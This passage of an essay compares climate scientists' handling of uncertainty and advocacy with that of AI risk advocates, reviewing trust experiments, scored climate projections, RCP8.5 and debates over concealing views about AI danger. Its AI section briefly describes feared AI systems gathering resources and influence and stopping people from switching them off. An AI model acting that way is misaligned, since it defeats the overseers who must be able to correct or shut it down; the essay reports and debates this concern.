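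Half the respondents then read that storm surge could make the effects of sea-level rise worse "in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit of giving the full range, and high trust fell to 4.9 points below its level among people who had read only the single estimate. Howe and her colleagues attribute the loss to uncertainty that scientists can't put limits on, which would fit the poor results for vague statements in the other experiments. But the sentence about storm surge also introduced another danger, so some people may have trusted the scientists less because the message was more alarming. The experiment can't separate that reaction from a dislike of open-ended doubt. The increase in trust from giving the full range is also uncertain, because it comes from one experiment and Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty raised trust.

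In Stanford News, Howe suggests that scientists could emphasize uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid "overwhelming the public" with factors that nobody can quantify. This is sensible communication advice, but following it strictly would recreate Schneider's bind. For example, a scientist who leaves out storm surge because mentioning it lowers trust is hiding a doubt to be more effective, and coastal residents will underestimate their danger. She could instead put bounds on the doubt by offering her own rough odds of severe storm damage, as Schneider recommended. But she has to believe those odds, because if she makes up limits to please her audience, she is claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

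### Does urging a policy cost credibility?

Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy makes a scientist less credible. In the summer of 2014, they showed American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to a team member's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 participants found Wilson no less credible when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one of his two specific recommendations. They became more suspicious only when he made the other, a call for new nuclear power plants.

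Donner, who had placed scientists' public judgments on a continuum from science to advocacy, welcomed the findings in a commentary. But he warned that scientists shouldn't take them as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017). Nuclear power was a single example, and it didn't show whether people objected to Wilson taking a side or only to the side he took.

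Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 American adults an opinion article by Wilson on one of four topics. One version only described the danger, another added a mild proposal, and another added a contentious one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the contentious one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot. The table shows how much each proposal changed Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the article that made no proposal. Differences of 0.26 or more were statistically significant.

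| Topic | Mild proposal | Contentious proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Compulsory flu shots were the only proposal that clearly hurt him. The three significant gains deserve less weight, because with eight comparisons there is up to about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The flu result was too strong to dismiss that way. A programming error also gave people eight buttons labeled from 1 to 7, which may have made their answers less precise, although the same error affected every version.

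Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, asked people directly what they wanted from scientists. Majorities in both countries agreed that scientists should advocate for climate-related policies "in general", according to *Out With the Old Deniers In With The New*, a post on the partisan blog Daily Kos that quotes the survey statement. In Scientific American, researchers reported that their own survey found the public "less keen about advocacy for particular plans". This fits the experiments, where Wilson lost credibility over reactors and compulsory vaccination. People can approve of advocacy in general and still think less of a scientist who advocates something they oppose.

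*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) extends these results to street protest. In the study, 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest, either a legal march or an illegal action that ended in arrests. In some versions, a fictional environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part in it. The researchers had submitted their hypotheses and methods for review in advance, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the data. Taking part didn't damage the credibility of the scientist or of environmental scientists generally. But the scientist's involvement didn't reduce support for oil and gas drilling or increase support for the activists. If that holds outside a survey, a scientist who joins a protest may keep her credibility without being effective.

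Other evidence is less reassuring. Schneider advised advocates to state their values openly, but in two experiments, *Values in environmental research* found that scientists who do so may lose credibility, depending partly on whether the audience shares those values and whether the scientists are reporting findings or recommending a policy. The study also concludes that scientists may have an ethical duty to be open about their values anyway. Schneider's advice may therefore be a reason to accept some loss of credibility rather than a way to avoid it.

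Taking sides in party politics can damage trust more. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* tested how people reacted to learning that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters trusted the journal less, and any gain among Biden supporters was too small to make up for it. The effects on belief in the scientific consensus about climate change were small and not statistically significant. A journal endorsing a candidate also differs greatly from a climate scientist calling for lower emissions, so this result qualifies the earlier findings but doesn't overturn them.

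*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a 2026 review by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, covers research on many forms of advocacy. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, the review found no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility, public trust or support for climate action, and the effects vary with the context. This conclusion is more cautious than that of Kotcher's team, who told climate scientists in 2017 that they had "considerable latitude" to advocate. It also counts against the belief that advocacy reliably destroys trust, which some scientists still give as a reason to stay out of public debate.

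### What the experiments can't measure

In most of these experiments, people read one short message from someone they had never heard of and immediately answered questions about it. Nobody replied to the message or shortened it. Schneider's critics quoted him for more than twenty years, and many people who saw the shortened versions probably never read anything else by him. An experiment that presents a scientist's whole statement can't show how people react to a version his opponents have shortened.

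Small effects could also add up. Suppose each hostile quotation reduces the share of people who trust a scientist by one percentage point. A survey with 600 people in each of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more, so the researchers would probably report no effect. Yet someone who saw a similar quotation every few months for years might come to trust the scientist much less. Nobody knows whether the losses would accumulate or whether people would get used to the quotations and ignore them.

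Real events may affect trust differently from invented ones. Dablander and colleagues cite a study by Motta, which found that the March for Science polarized attitudes toward scientists along party lines. Experiments with fictional scientists have often found no such difference between the parties. News coverage and political argument surrounded the march, while people who read about Dr. Wilson had only his words to judge.

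Dr. Wilson was also a stranger, and many Americans already doubted climate scientists. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23 percent of American adults thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Critics can present a real scientist as an example of what people already suspect, and the *Discover* passage suited that purpose well. Messling and colleagues found that climate scientists also worry about their standing with their peers, but the experiments surveyed only the public, so they can't show whether an advocate will lose other researchers' respect.

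Stating doubts could hurt scientists more than these experiments show, because opponents can quote them selectively. An opponent can take the forecast of 1 to 7 feet and quote only the 1 foot, or quote a scientist's admission of uncertainty and leave out what she is sure of. But the experiments may also miss much of the benefit of a caveat, because they measure trust immediately. A scientist who told people in 1988 that cold summers would still occur could have pointed to that caveat if the next summer was cold, but it would not have helped her until then.

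## Did climate scientists overstate the danger?

To tell whether climate scientists overstated the danger, researchers have to compare old forecasts with what happened. Schneider's remark, which critics offered as proof that scientists inflated their warnings, was about the media and can't show whether a forecast was too high. Researchers have thoroughly compared forecasts of global temperature with the record, and have also checked some of the emissions that forecasters assumed. Forecasts of the harm that warming does to harvests, coasts and people are much harder to check, and many of the scary scenarios were about harm.

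### How to score an old projection

To project warming, modelers assume how much carbon dioxide and other gases people will emit, then use physics to calculate the resulting warming. Emissions depend on how societies behave, as climate scientists point out on their blog RealClimate (2019), so a modeler can get the physics right and still project the wrong temperature.

Radiative forcing is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square meter. Suppose a model projected 0.30 °C of warming per decade, based on forcing growing by 0.5 watts per decade. If forcing grew by only 0.4 watts and the world warmed by 0.24 °C, the projection was 25 percent too warm. But dividing warming by forcing gives 0.6 °C per watt in both cases, so the model's physics was right and the whole error came from the assumed emissions.

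Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), scored 17 projections both ways, starting with models from 1970 and using observations up to 2017. To compare the physics, they multiplied the warming per watt by 3.7, the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. In the example above, that gives 2.2 °C for both the model and the real world. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

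The uncorrected score measures the accuracy of the forecast people heard. A city that built defenses for 0.30 °C of warming per decade would have overbuilt whatever the reason for the error, so correcting for emissions may look like an excuse. The correction is still useful for judging whether people should trust the same physics next time.

### What the old models got right

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three were too cool. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that modelers had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

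They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming the temperature wouldn't change. The average was 0.69 by either method. The table shows the scores for Schneider's two projections and some of the best-known others.

| Projection | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after correcting for forcing | Projected warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Too low |
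| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 0.76 | 0.82 | Too high |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | Consistent |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 | Too high |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 | Too high |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 | Too low |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Consistent |

Schneider's 1971 projection, which he later corrected, showed too little warming. It had the lowest temperature score of all because it underestimated how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. His 1981 projection showed too much warming, but its warming per watt was consistent with observations. This is some evidence that he did not habitually exaggerate warming, although two projections are very few, and the 1971 paper also contained a dramatic warning about cooling.

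Critics have concentrated on the three scenarios that Hansen presented in 1988. He said scenario A "must eventually be on the high side of reality", called B perhaps the most plausible, and made C a case of drastic emission cuts. The critics were right that scenario B predicted too much warming, by about 54 percent as of 2017. Its forcing had grown 27 percent faster than the real forcing, mainly because Hansen's group expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the old refrigerants. Correcting for the excess forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) still leaves about 20 percent too much warming per watt. That is within the uncertainty of the measurements, and part of it arises because models report air temperature everywhere while the observations use water temperature at sea.

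The gap has since narrowed. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, with data through 2025, puts the observed warming since 1984 at 0.23 °C per decade, compared with 0.35 for scenario A, 0.29 for B and 0.15 for C. B's warming rate is therefore about 26 percent too high. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 54 percent, because the two calculations start in different years, and the last few years have been exceptionally hot.

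The correction for forcing has limits too. Scenario C kept forcing roughly constant after 2000, which makes its warming per watt misleading and explains why its score falls so sharply. Schmidt, one of the study's authors, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, so he had an interest in the result, but the team published its data and code for anyone to check. More importantly, the study tests only global average temperature. A model can predict that well and still be wrong about whether farmland in the middle of a continent will dry out, one of the dangers Schneider talked about in 1988.

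### Newer models and faster warming

More advanced climate models have not always been more accurate. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather compares the models used in the last three IPCC assessments with observed warming since 1970. On average, the models for the 2007 report were almost exactly right, those for 2013 warmed about 10 percent too fast, and those for 2021 warmed about 23 to 25 percent too fast. The 2021 set included several "hot models" that warmed by more than 5 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC recognized the problem and based its 2021 projections on its own assessment of the evidence instead of a simple average of the models. Anyone who used that average would have overstated the likely warming.

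Over the past 15 years, however, the world has warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade, faster than nearly all the models behind the 2013 report projected. Hausfather thinks natural variation probably explains some of this, because the period began with a strong La Niña and 2024 had an El Niño, the warm phase of the same Pacific cycle. He and his co-authors estimate the human contribution at about 0.27 °C per decade, and he thinks it is too early to say whether the hot models were right. Foster and Rahmstorf, whose study Lenssen (2026) discusses in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, concluded that warming has accelerated significantly. Another study, covered in IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, suggests that official projections are too low. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales called that "a plausible conclusion" but said a better answer would need better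 models.

By 2025, people had warmed the world by 1.37 °C, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026). Schneider's generation of climate scientists was right that substantial warming was coming, whatever the faults of particular models.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Critics have a much better case about emissions. RCP8.5 is a scenario from 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, and 8.5 is the forcing in 2100. In *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain that researchers chose it from the "baseline" scenarios, which assume no further climate policy, to represent the high end of the range, at about the 90th percentile. It wasn't absurd at the time, because emissions had risen by 30 percent in a decade and clean energy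 was expensive.

Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing. The three climate researchers blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modelers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop treating it as the most likely outcome.

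The team that designs scenarios for climate models has now dropped SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues write that emissions that high "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) compares the old and new scenarios using the same simple climate model. Warming by 2100 reaches 4.7 °C under SSP5-8.5, 3.3 °C under the new high scenario, and 2.9 °C under the new medium scenario, which assumes policies stay as they were in 2025.

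Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate that progress in policy and technology accounts for about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C between RCP8.5 and the present course. They measure that progress from the average of the published baselines, about 3.5 °C. If they are right, anyone who called RCP8.5 business as usual overstated the expected warming by about a degree. The estimate is rough, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policies.

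Revkin's *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History* reprints the energy analyst Michael Liebreich's argument that RCP8.5 was implausible from the start and that calling it "no longer" plausible is a fig leaf. Liebreich counts 105,000 papers on Google Scholar that mention the scenario and suspects that most use it inappropriately. The count doesn't establish this, because it includes papers that criticize the scenario or legitimately use it to study a worst case. But he also names a clear example of misuse, the US National Climate Assessments, which measured the benefits of action by comparing RCP8.5 with a much lower scenario. Journalists and campaigners spread the mistake, but in that case they could cite an official scientific report.

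Liebreich favors urgent emissions cuts, and he makes the ethical objection to the *Discover* passage better than most of Schneider's opponents did. He calls it morally wrong to exaggerate science to stir up fear, even for a desirable policy. Pielke (2026), a political scientist and longtime critic of RCP8.5, argues in *The Retreat Continues* that tens of thousands of studies now need careful reconsideration. He also expects people to misuse the new high scenario in the same way, although its designers say plainly that it is not business as usual.

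Stating odds might have prevented much of this. Schneider wanted scientists to say how likely each outcome was, but scenario designers have generally refused. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and give no probabilities even for the new scenarios, because the available methods rely on judgments that many researchers don't share. Their caution is understandable, but readers who see a scenario without odds have to guess them, and many guessed far too high for RCP8.5.

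Other people have drawn stronger conclusions from the change than it supports. Donald Trump said that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The scenarios come from a research program that the IPCC draws on, and they describe what would happen if emissions followed a given path, without predicting that they will. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* uses the retirement as evidence against the idea of a climate crisis. But the medium scenario gives 2.2 to 3.9 °C of warming in 2100, and the high one could still exceed 4 °C. The IPCC has also raised its estimates of the risks at a given level of warming.

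The designers also dropped the most hopeful scenario. Warming now exceeds 1.5 °C for a time even in their lowest scenario. Van Vuuren told Harvey (2026, *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*) that "we are in a much worse situation" than 15 years ago.

### The 2025 Energy Department report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five skeptical researchers, including Curry and the meteorologist Roy Spencer. They argued that warming would do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good. They also said that climate models overestimate warming and that researchers rely on extreme scenarios.

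Spencer repeated those last two complaints in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, where he blamed much of "global warming alarmism" on publications that favor the hottest models and excessive emissions scenarios. One reviewer had objected that the comparison of scenarios with actual emissions ignored changes in land use. Spencer replied that he had removed land use from the scenarios too, so the two were comparable.

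More than 85 climate researchers answered the report in September 2025 with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the report of citing studies selectively, misrepresenting some of them and choosing data that suited its case. They disputed many of its claims, including those about extreme weather and the benefits of carbon dioxide to plants.

The report was right about the highest emissions scenario and partly right about the latest models. The designers of the new scenarios have since effectively confirmed the first point. Neither point is enough to support the report's larger conclusion, because the older models projected global warming well without the hot models' high sensitivity, and the new medium scenario reaches nearly 3 °C without the emissions of RCP8.5. Comparing models with measured temperatures also cannot show whether 3 °C would do little harm.

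### Where scientists and storytellers went too far

Blaming climate change for a single disaster is another way to overstate the danger. In the earlier example of the loaded die, warming doubled the yearly chance of a ruined harvest from 5 to 10 percent. Over a century, a farmer would expect ten ruined harvests instead of five, and nobody could tell which were the extra ones. A scientist could fairly say that warming had doubled the chance of a ruined harvest, but the evidence wouldn't support a headline that warming caused this year's failure. The case for blaming warming was even weaker for the 1988 drought, which researchers mostly traced to conditions in the Pacific.

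Some scientists have made dramatic predictions that failed. In a RealClimate essay on worst cases, Schmidt criticizes Peter Wadhams and Wieslaw Maslowski for predicting the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s. He says they did little more than extend a curve and were far too confident in the result. He also mentions a 2008 claim that global cooling was imminent, so not all dramatic predictions exaggerate warming. The IPCC also made a serious mistake when it said in its 2007 volume on impacts that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 or sooner. In 2010 it admitted that it had poor grounds for this claim.

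Popular writers have focused on worst cases more often. Schmidt discusses "The Uninhabitable Earth", a widely read *New York* magazine article by David Wallace-Wells, and Eric Holthaus's "Ice Apocalypse", about Antarctica. Scientists responded to both in detail, and one group checked Wallace-Wells's article claim by claim. Schmidt doesn't object to writing about worst cases, and he thinks dismissing plausible ones makes them more likely. But he says scientists can rule out some disasters, such as an imminent methane release large enough to alter the global climate, or the sudden freeze in the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Writers can't justify including these by saying the future is uncertain.

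### Did scientists understate it instead?

Some researchers think climate scientists more often understate the danger than overstate it. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), Hansen argued that scientists who study ice sheets were reluctant to admit that the ice might break up quickly. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues suggested more broadly that scientists tend toward "erring on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and they ask for stronger evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion. Their examples included the ozone layer over the Arctic and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

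West Antarctica is the most important case because much of its ice rests on ground below sea level, where the ocean can reach and melt it. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections, which Keohane and his co-authors discussed, ranged from 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s but left out any future acceleration of the ice's flow into the sea. In 2021 the panel's main range went up to about a meter by 2100, and the panel said it couldn't rule out nearly two meters. The upper figures from both years assume very high emissions of the kind that scenario designers have now dropped, so different emissions assumptions don't explain the increase.

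Schmidt is not convinced that reticence explains such cases. He thinks they show scientists preferring quantities they can calculate to risks they can only describe. He also points out that the two reticence papers are full of the sort of caveats they criticize. In his best counterexample, also about Antarctica, researchers published a dramatic estimate of how fast collapsing ice cliffs could raise the sea. Others later lowered it because they had better statistics, not because they wanted to play down the danger.

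Another climate scientist replied under the essay that people willing to make dramatic predictions are exceptions. He wrote that colleagues may ridicule a scientist who makes one, and that an assessment that needs everyone's agreement will drift toward what all its authors can accept. This seems plausible but is difficult to test, because scientists who hold back for fear of ridicule are unlikely to say so. If such reticence were widespread, past projections should have been too low, but the temperature projections weren't. The argument is more convincing for ice sheets, where scientists lacked good models and had to decide what to do about a risk they couldn't calculate.

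Schmidt also considers whether scientists might deliberately hide the worst cases for fear that despair would stop people acting. He calls this a "reverse double ethical bind", because a scientist would have to understate the danger to win support for reducing it. He sees little evidence that scientists do this, and notes that they can't know in advance how the public will respond. Anyone who plans to exaggerate has the same problem.

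### The bets that Simon refused

Simon tested the pessimists by asking them to bet, which was a better test than quoting them. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues bet him that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Adjusted for inflation, the prices fell, and Simon won. Schneider had no part in the bet, but Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) notes that people have often cited the result as evidence that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers.

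On May 12, 1995, Simon offered a new bet in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that any trend in material human welfare would improve. Three days later, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and Schneider offered to bet him $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse over ten years.

Five of the trends concerned the air. Ehrlich and Schneider bet that 2002 to 2004 would be warmer than 1992 to 1994, that there would be more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone, and that Asia would emit more sulfur dioxide. Six were about land and food. They expected declines in the amount of fertile cropland, farm soil, rice and wheat, and ocean fish caught per person, in firewood per person in poor countries, and in the area of untouched tropical rainforest. The remaining four were fewer surviving species, more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts, and a wider gap between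 the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

Simon refused all 15 bets. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the Olympics and they had offered to bet on the weather or the condition of the track. He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, food supply and deaths from skin cancer, instead of conditions that might or might not affect it. He also thought that countries often clean up their pollution as they grow richer, and that bad government policies caused some environmental problems that free markets could have solved.

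In *Care to Wager Again?* (2021), Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak worked out who would have won the bets. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes their results in *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It. By 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 bets and Simon one, with three too unclear to call. With data up to the most recent year available, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, again with three unclear. One reason for the change is that AIDS deaths rose sharply after 1994 and later fell.

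Simon would have won easily on the measures he preferred. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 by 2004 and 72.6 by 2018. The average person also ate more fish, because fish farming more than made up for the smaller ocean catch. Only skin cancer went slightly against him. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated Simon's optimism.

Each side had picked measures on which it was likely to win. A bet is good evidence only when the two sides expect different results, and Simon had no reason to doubt that carbon dioxide would keep rising. If he put the chance of that at 95 percent and Schneider put it at 99 percent, the rise would have given an onlooker who had trusted them equally almost no reason to favor either. Even the bet on temperature favored Ehrlich and Schneider, because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had cooled the baseline years they chose.

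Life expectancy isn't a test of Schneider's warning either. It can rise while warming does harm, if medicine and economic growth do more good. Schneider also expected the large changes to come around the middle of the 21st century. A bet on conditions in 2050 would have been a fairer test, but neither man could have expected to live to see the result.

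## How do people who warn about AI face the same choice?

Hausfather and colleagues could check old climate projections against what happened because the years the projections covered had passed. Nobody can yet do this for the central forecast about artificial intelligence, which concerns machines that don't exist. AI risk advocates, who publicly urge action because AI might cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, are therefore asking people to trust their judgment. Like climate scientists in 1988, they can win attention with frightening scenarios. But many also want to be heard by officials who may dismiss anything that sounds like science fiction, so they have a reason to say less than they believe.

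### What advocates fear, and where the odds come from

Developers train an AI system on examples and rewards instead of writing its goals line by line, and they can't fully check what it has learned. People who warn about AI fear that a system far more capable than humans could pursue an aim nobody intended, gather money, computers and influence, and stop anyone from switching it off. They also worry that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

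Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the kind of model that concerns him most. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be only a year or two away, or considerably further off.

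There are no earlier superhuman machines from which to estimate the odds of disaster. Experiments on today's models are relevant, but people still have to judge how far the results apply to much stronger ones. Estimates of the risk are therefore mostly subjective probabilities, and they vary widely. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) contrasts colleagues who put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 25 percent with others who put it above 90. A commenter on the piece recalled that one well-known skeptic put it at about 1 percent.

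The numbers also refer to different events, and speakers don't always say which. The Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. Someone else's "10 percent" might cover any permanent loss of human control, with no deadline. Two people who agree about the risk of extinction can honestly state different numbers if only one of them gives a deadline.

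### Is it a lie to keep quiet?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused much of the AI safety community of hiding what it believed. They wanted a halt to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. When they discussed this with researchers, investors and politicians, they kept hearing that a halt would be best but isn't feasible, and that anyone who demands one will seem extreme and lose influence over feasible measures. These people concluded that it is wiser to speak tactically while avoiding outright falsehoods. They were worrying about the Overton window, the range of opinions that someone can voice at a given time without seeming extreme.

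Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that "predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the motive. Schneider had talked of balancing honesty against effectiveness, but Leahy and Alfour thought people should be honest about grave matters even if they expect honesty to make disaster more likely.

Their practical argument is more persuasive than their definition. Suppose ten advisers privately favor a halt, but each recommends only mild regulation because a halt sounds extreme. An official who consults all ten will conclude that no serious person wants a halt. When an eleventh adviser asks for one, the official will call it a fringe view, and the other ten will take this as proof that they were right to keep quiet. Their silence has narrowed the Overton window. Speaking first would hurt any one of them, though they might all gain by speaking together.

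Leahy and Alfour said this was already happening with responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, an AI company promises to test its models as they become more capable, and to add safeguards or stop if the models prove too dangerous in testing. They said safety researchers praised these policies loudly but said little about their private view that AGI work should stop. Other people then told Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority. Most of their evidence came from private conversations, so readers couldn't check how many researchers privately held this view.

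They did name Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center at the time, and called his silence the loudest. Christiano replied beneath the essay that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He wrote that he often said building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, and that he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. His fears were also public. The campaign group Control AI had been driving a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of him giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 50 percent chance of doom overall. He had not called for an immediate halt, but the reasons he gave explain that without assuming he hid his views.

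Another commenter thought Leahy and Alfour had misdescribed what people believed by joining two claims, that the risk of everyone dying exceeds 10 percent and that all AGI work should already have stopped. The commenter gave a rough estimate of 35 percent for the chance of doom, but thought that good scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5 percent, partly by stopping development where that looked necessary. Someone with these beliefs isn't hiding a preference for a halt when she campaigns for regulation. She would still mislead people if she let them think she put the current risk at 1 percent.

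A pause is also harder to specify than it sounds. If companies stop training larger models while engineers keep improving chips and software, they can make a sudden jump when the pause ends, a problem researchers call an overhang. The same commenter thought an adequate pause would mean asking chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down, and that this complexity was a major reason people didn't simply endorse "a pause". The complexity is a good reason to refuse a slogan, but a weaker reason never to mention that one would like the whole industry to slow down, since that takes only a sentence.

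One of Christiano's colleagues objected to the accusation itself. The colleague argued that if you treat someone's words as a calculated move, you can no longer take them at face value, and the two of you can't work out the truth together. Leahy and Alfour had made this worse by saying that people lied "for personal gain", by which they partly meant influence. Another reader pointed out that a person may want influence to prevent a disaster. The colleague's rule against charges of bad faith allows an exception for strong evidence, but Leahy and Alfour published very little evidence.

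Their definition of lying is also too broad. One commenter takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it in brief conversations, so people predictably assume the commenter takes none, but nobody would call that a lie. John's test handles such cases better because he judges silence by what an audience will infer from it, given what they expect to hear. People don't expect to hear about a stranger's supplements, but a legislator who asks an expert about the dangers of AI does expect to hear about the largest one.

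The commenters argued about a real example from a Senate hearing, where a senator asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. The first two played the idea down, by one commenter's account, and the third, Jason Matheny, said he didn't know. One commenter thought this would be a lie if Matheny privately took the danger seriously. Another watched the recording and replied that the senator had ended by asking how soon the problems might come, a question Matheny could honestly answer that way. A third called the answer "hiding" rather than lying. None of them knew what Matheny believed, so they couldn't say whether he had concealed anything.

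*on lies and liars*, a follow-up to the 2023 essay, describes a critic who cited the witness's oath that Schneider used in *Discover*. The oath requires "the whole truth" as well as the truth, and the critic concluded that leaving something out can't be lying, or the oath wouldn't need the extra words. He may be right about the word "lie", but courts add those words because a witness can do serious harm by leaving things out, and so can an expert who advises a government.

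### Soares's case for plain speech

Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks many advocates, especially in Washington, talk about a danger they consider minor, because it seems more respectable than the one that worries them. He describes a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning anyone gave was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that it might start within three years.

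Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what one thinks the real problem is, which a person can do while being polite and admitting that others disagree. He objects when someone who believes the danger is large says that even a very small chance of it deserves attention. This misreports her estimate, though it sounds careful. It also may not persuade, because people have learned to ignore appeals based on a tiny chance of a huge loss.

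His main evidence came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before it came out in 2025, they asked many people for endorsements. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. People he and Yudkowsky reached through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well.

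Soares discloses how this evidence was filtered. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately. He also lost track of whom he and Yudkowsky had asked, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. Even if the seven security professionals had been a random sample, five favorable answers out of seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 96 percent.

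A bigger problem is that Soares didn't send a milder book to similar people and count their endorsements too, which he would have needed to do to learn whether bluntness helped. Someone may also endorse a book because they think its subject deserves discussion, without accepting that everyone will die. The endorsements are evidence against the belief that respectable people will shun anyone who talks about extinction. But the officials who would praise the book only in private evidently still saw a risk in praising it publicly.

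Soares's advice could also lead an advocate to leave out her doubts. He thinks that if she wavers between a 25 and a 90 percent chance of disaster, she may leave an official with only vague uncertainty. He would rather she start with what she is sure of, such as that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. That is honest if she gives her odds when the official asks. If she omits them because they weaken the message, she makes the same concession as Schneider's scientists, who made little mention of their doubts.

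The plain statement that Soares wanted would have been an overstatement for one commenter, who thought in terms of a 25 percent risk. He said he couldn't honestly tell people that "this is ridiculous and should stop", because many ways of stopping might make things much worse. He compared demanding a stop to the Iranian leftists' confident demand for an end to the Shah's rule. They were right about the Shah but wrong about what would follow.

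### What the failure of SB 1047 showed

In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had friends among its drafters, and he had advised them to say explicitly that AI might cause human extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. He says that the early drafts had only slight enforcement powers, that legislators weakened even those, and that the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports.

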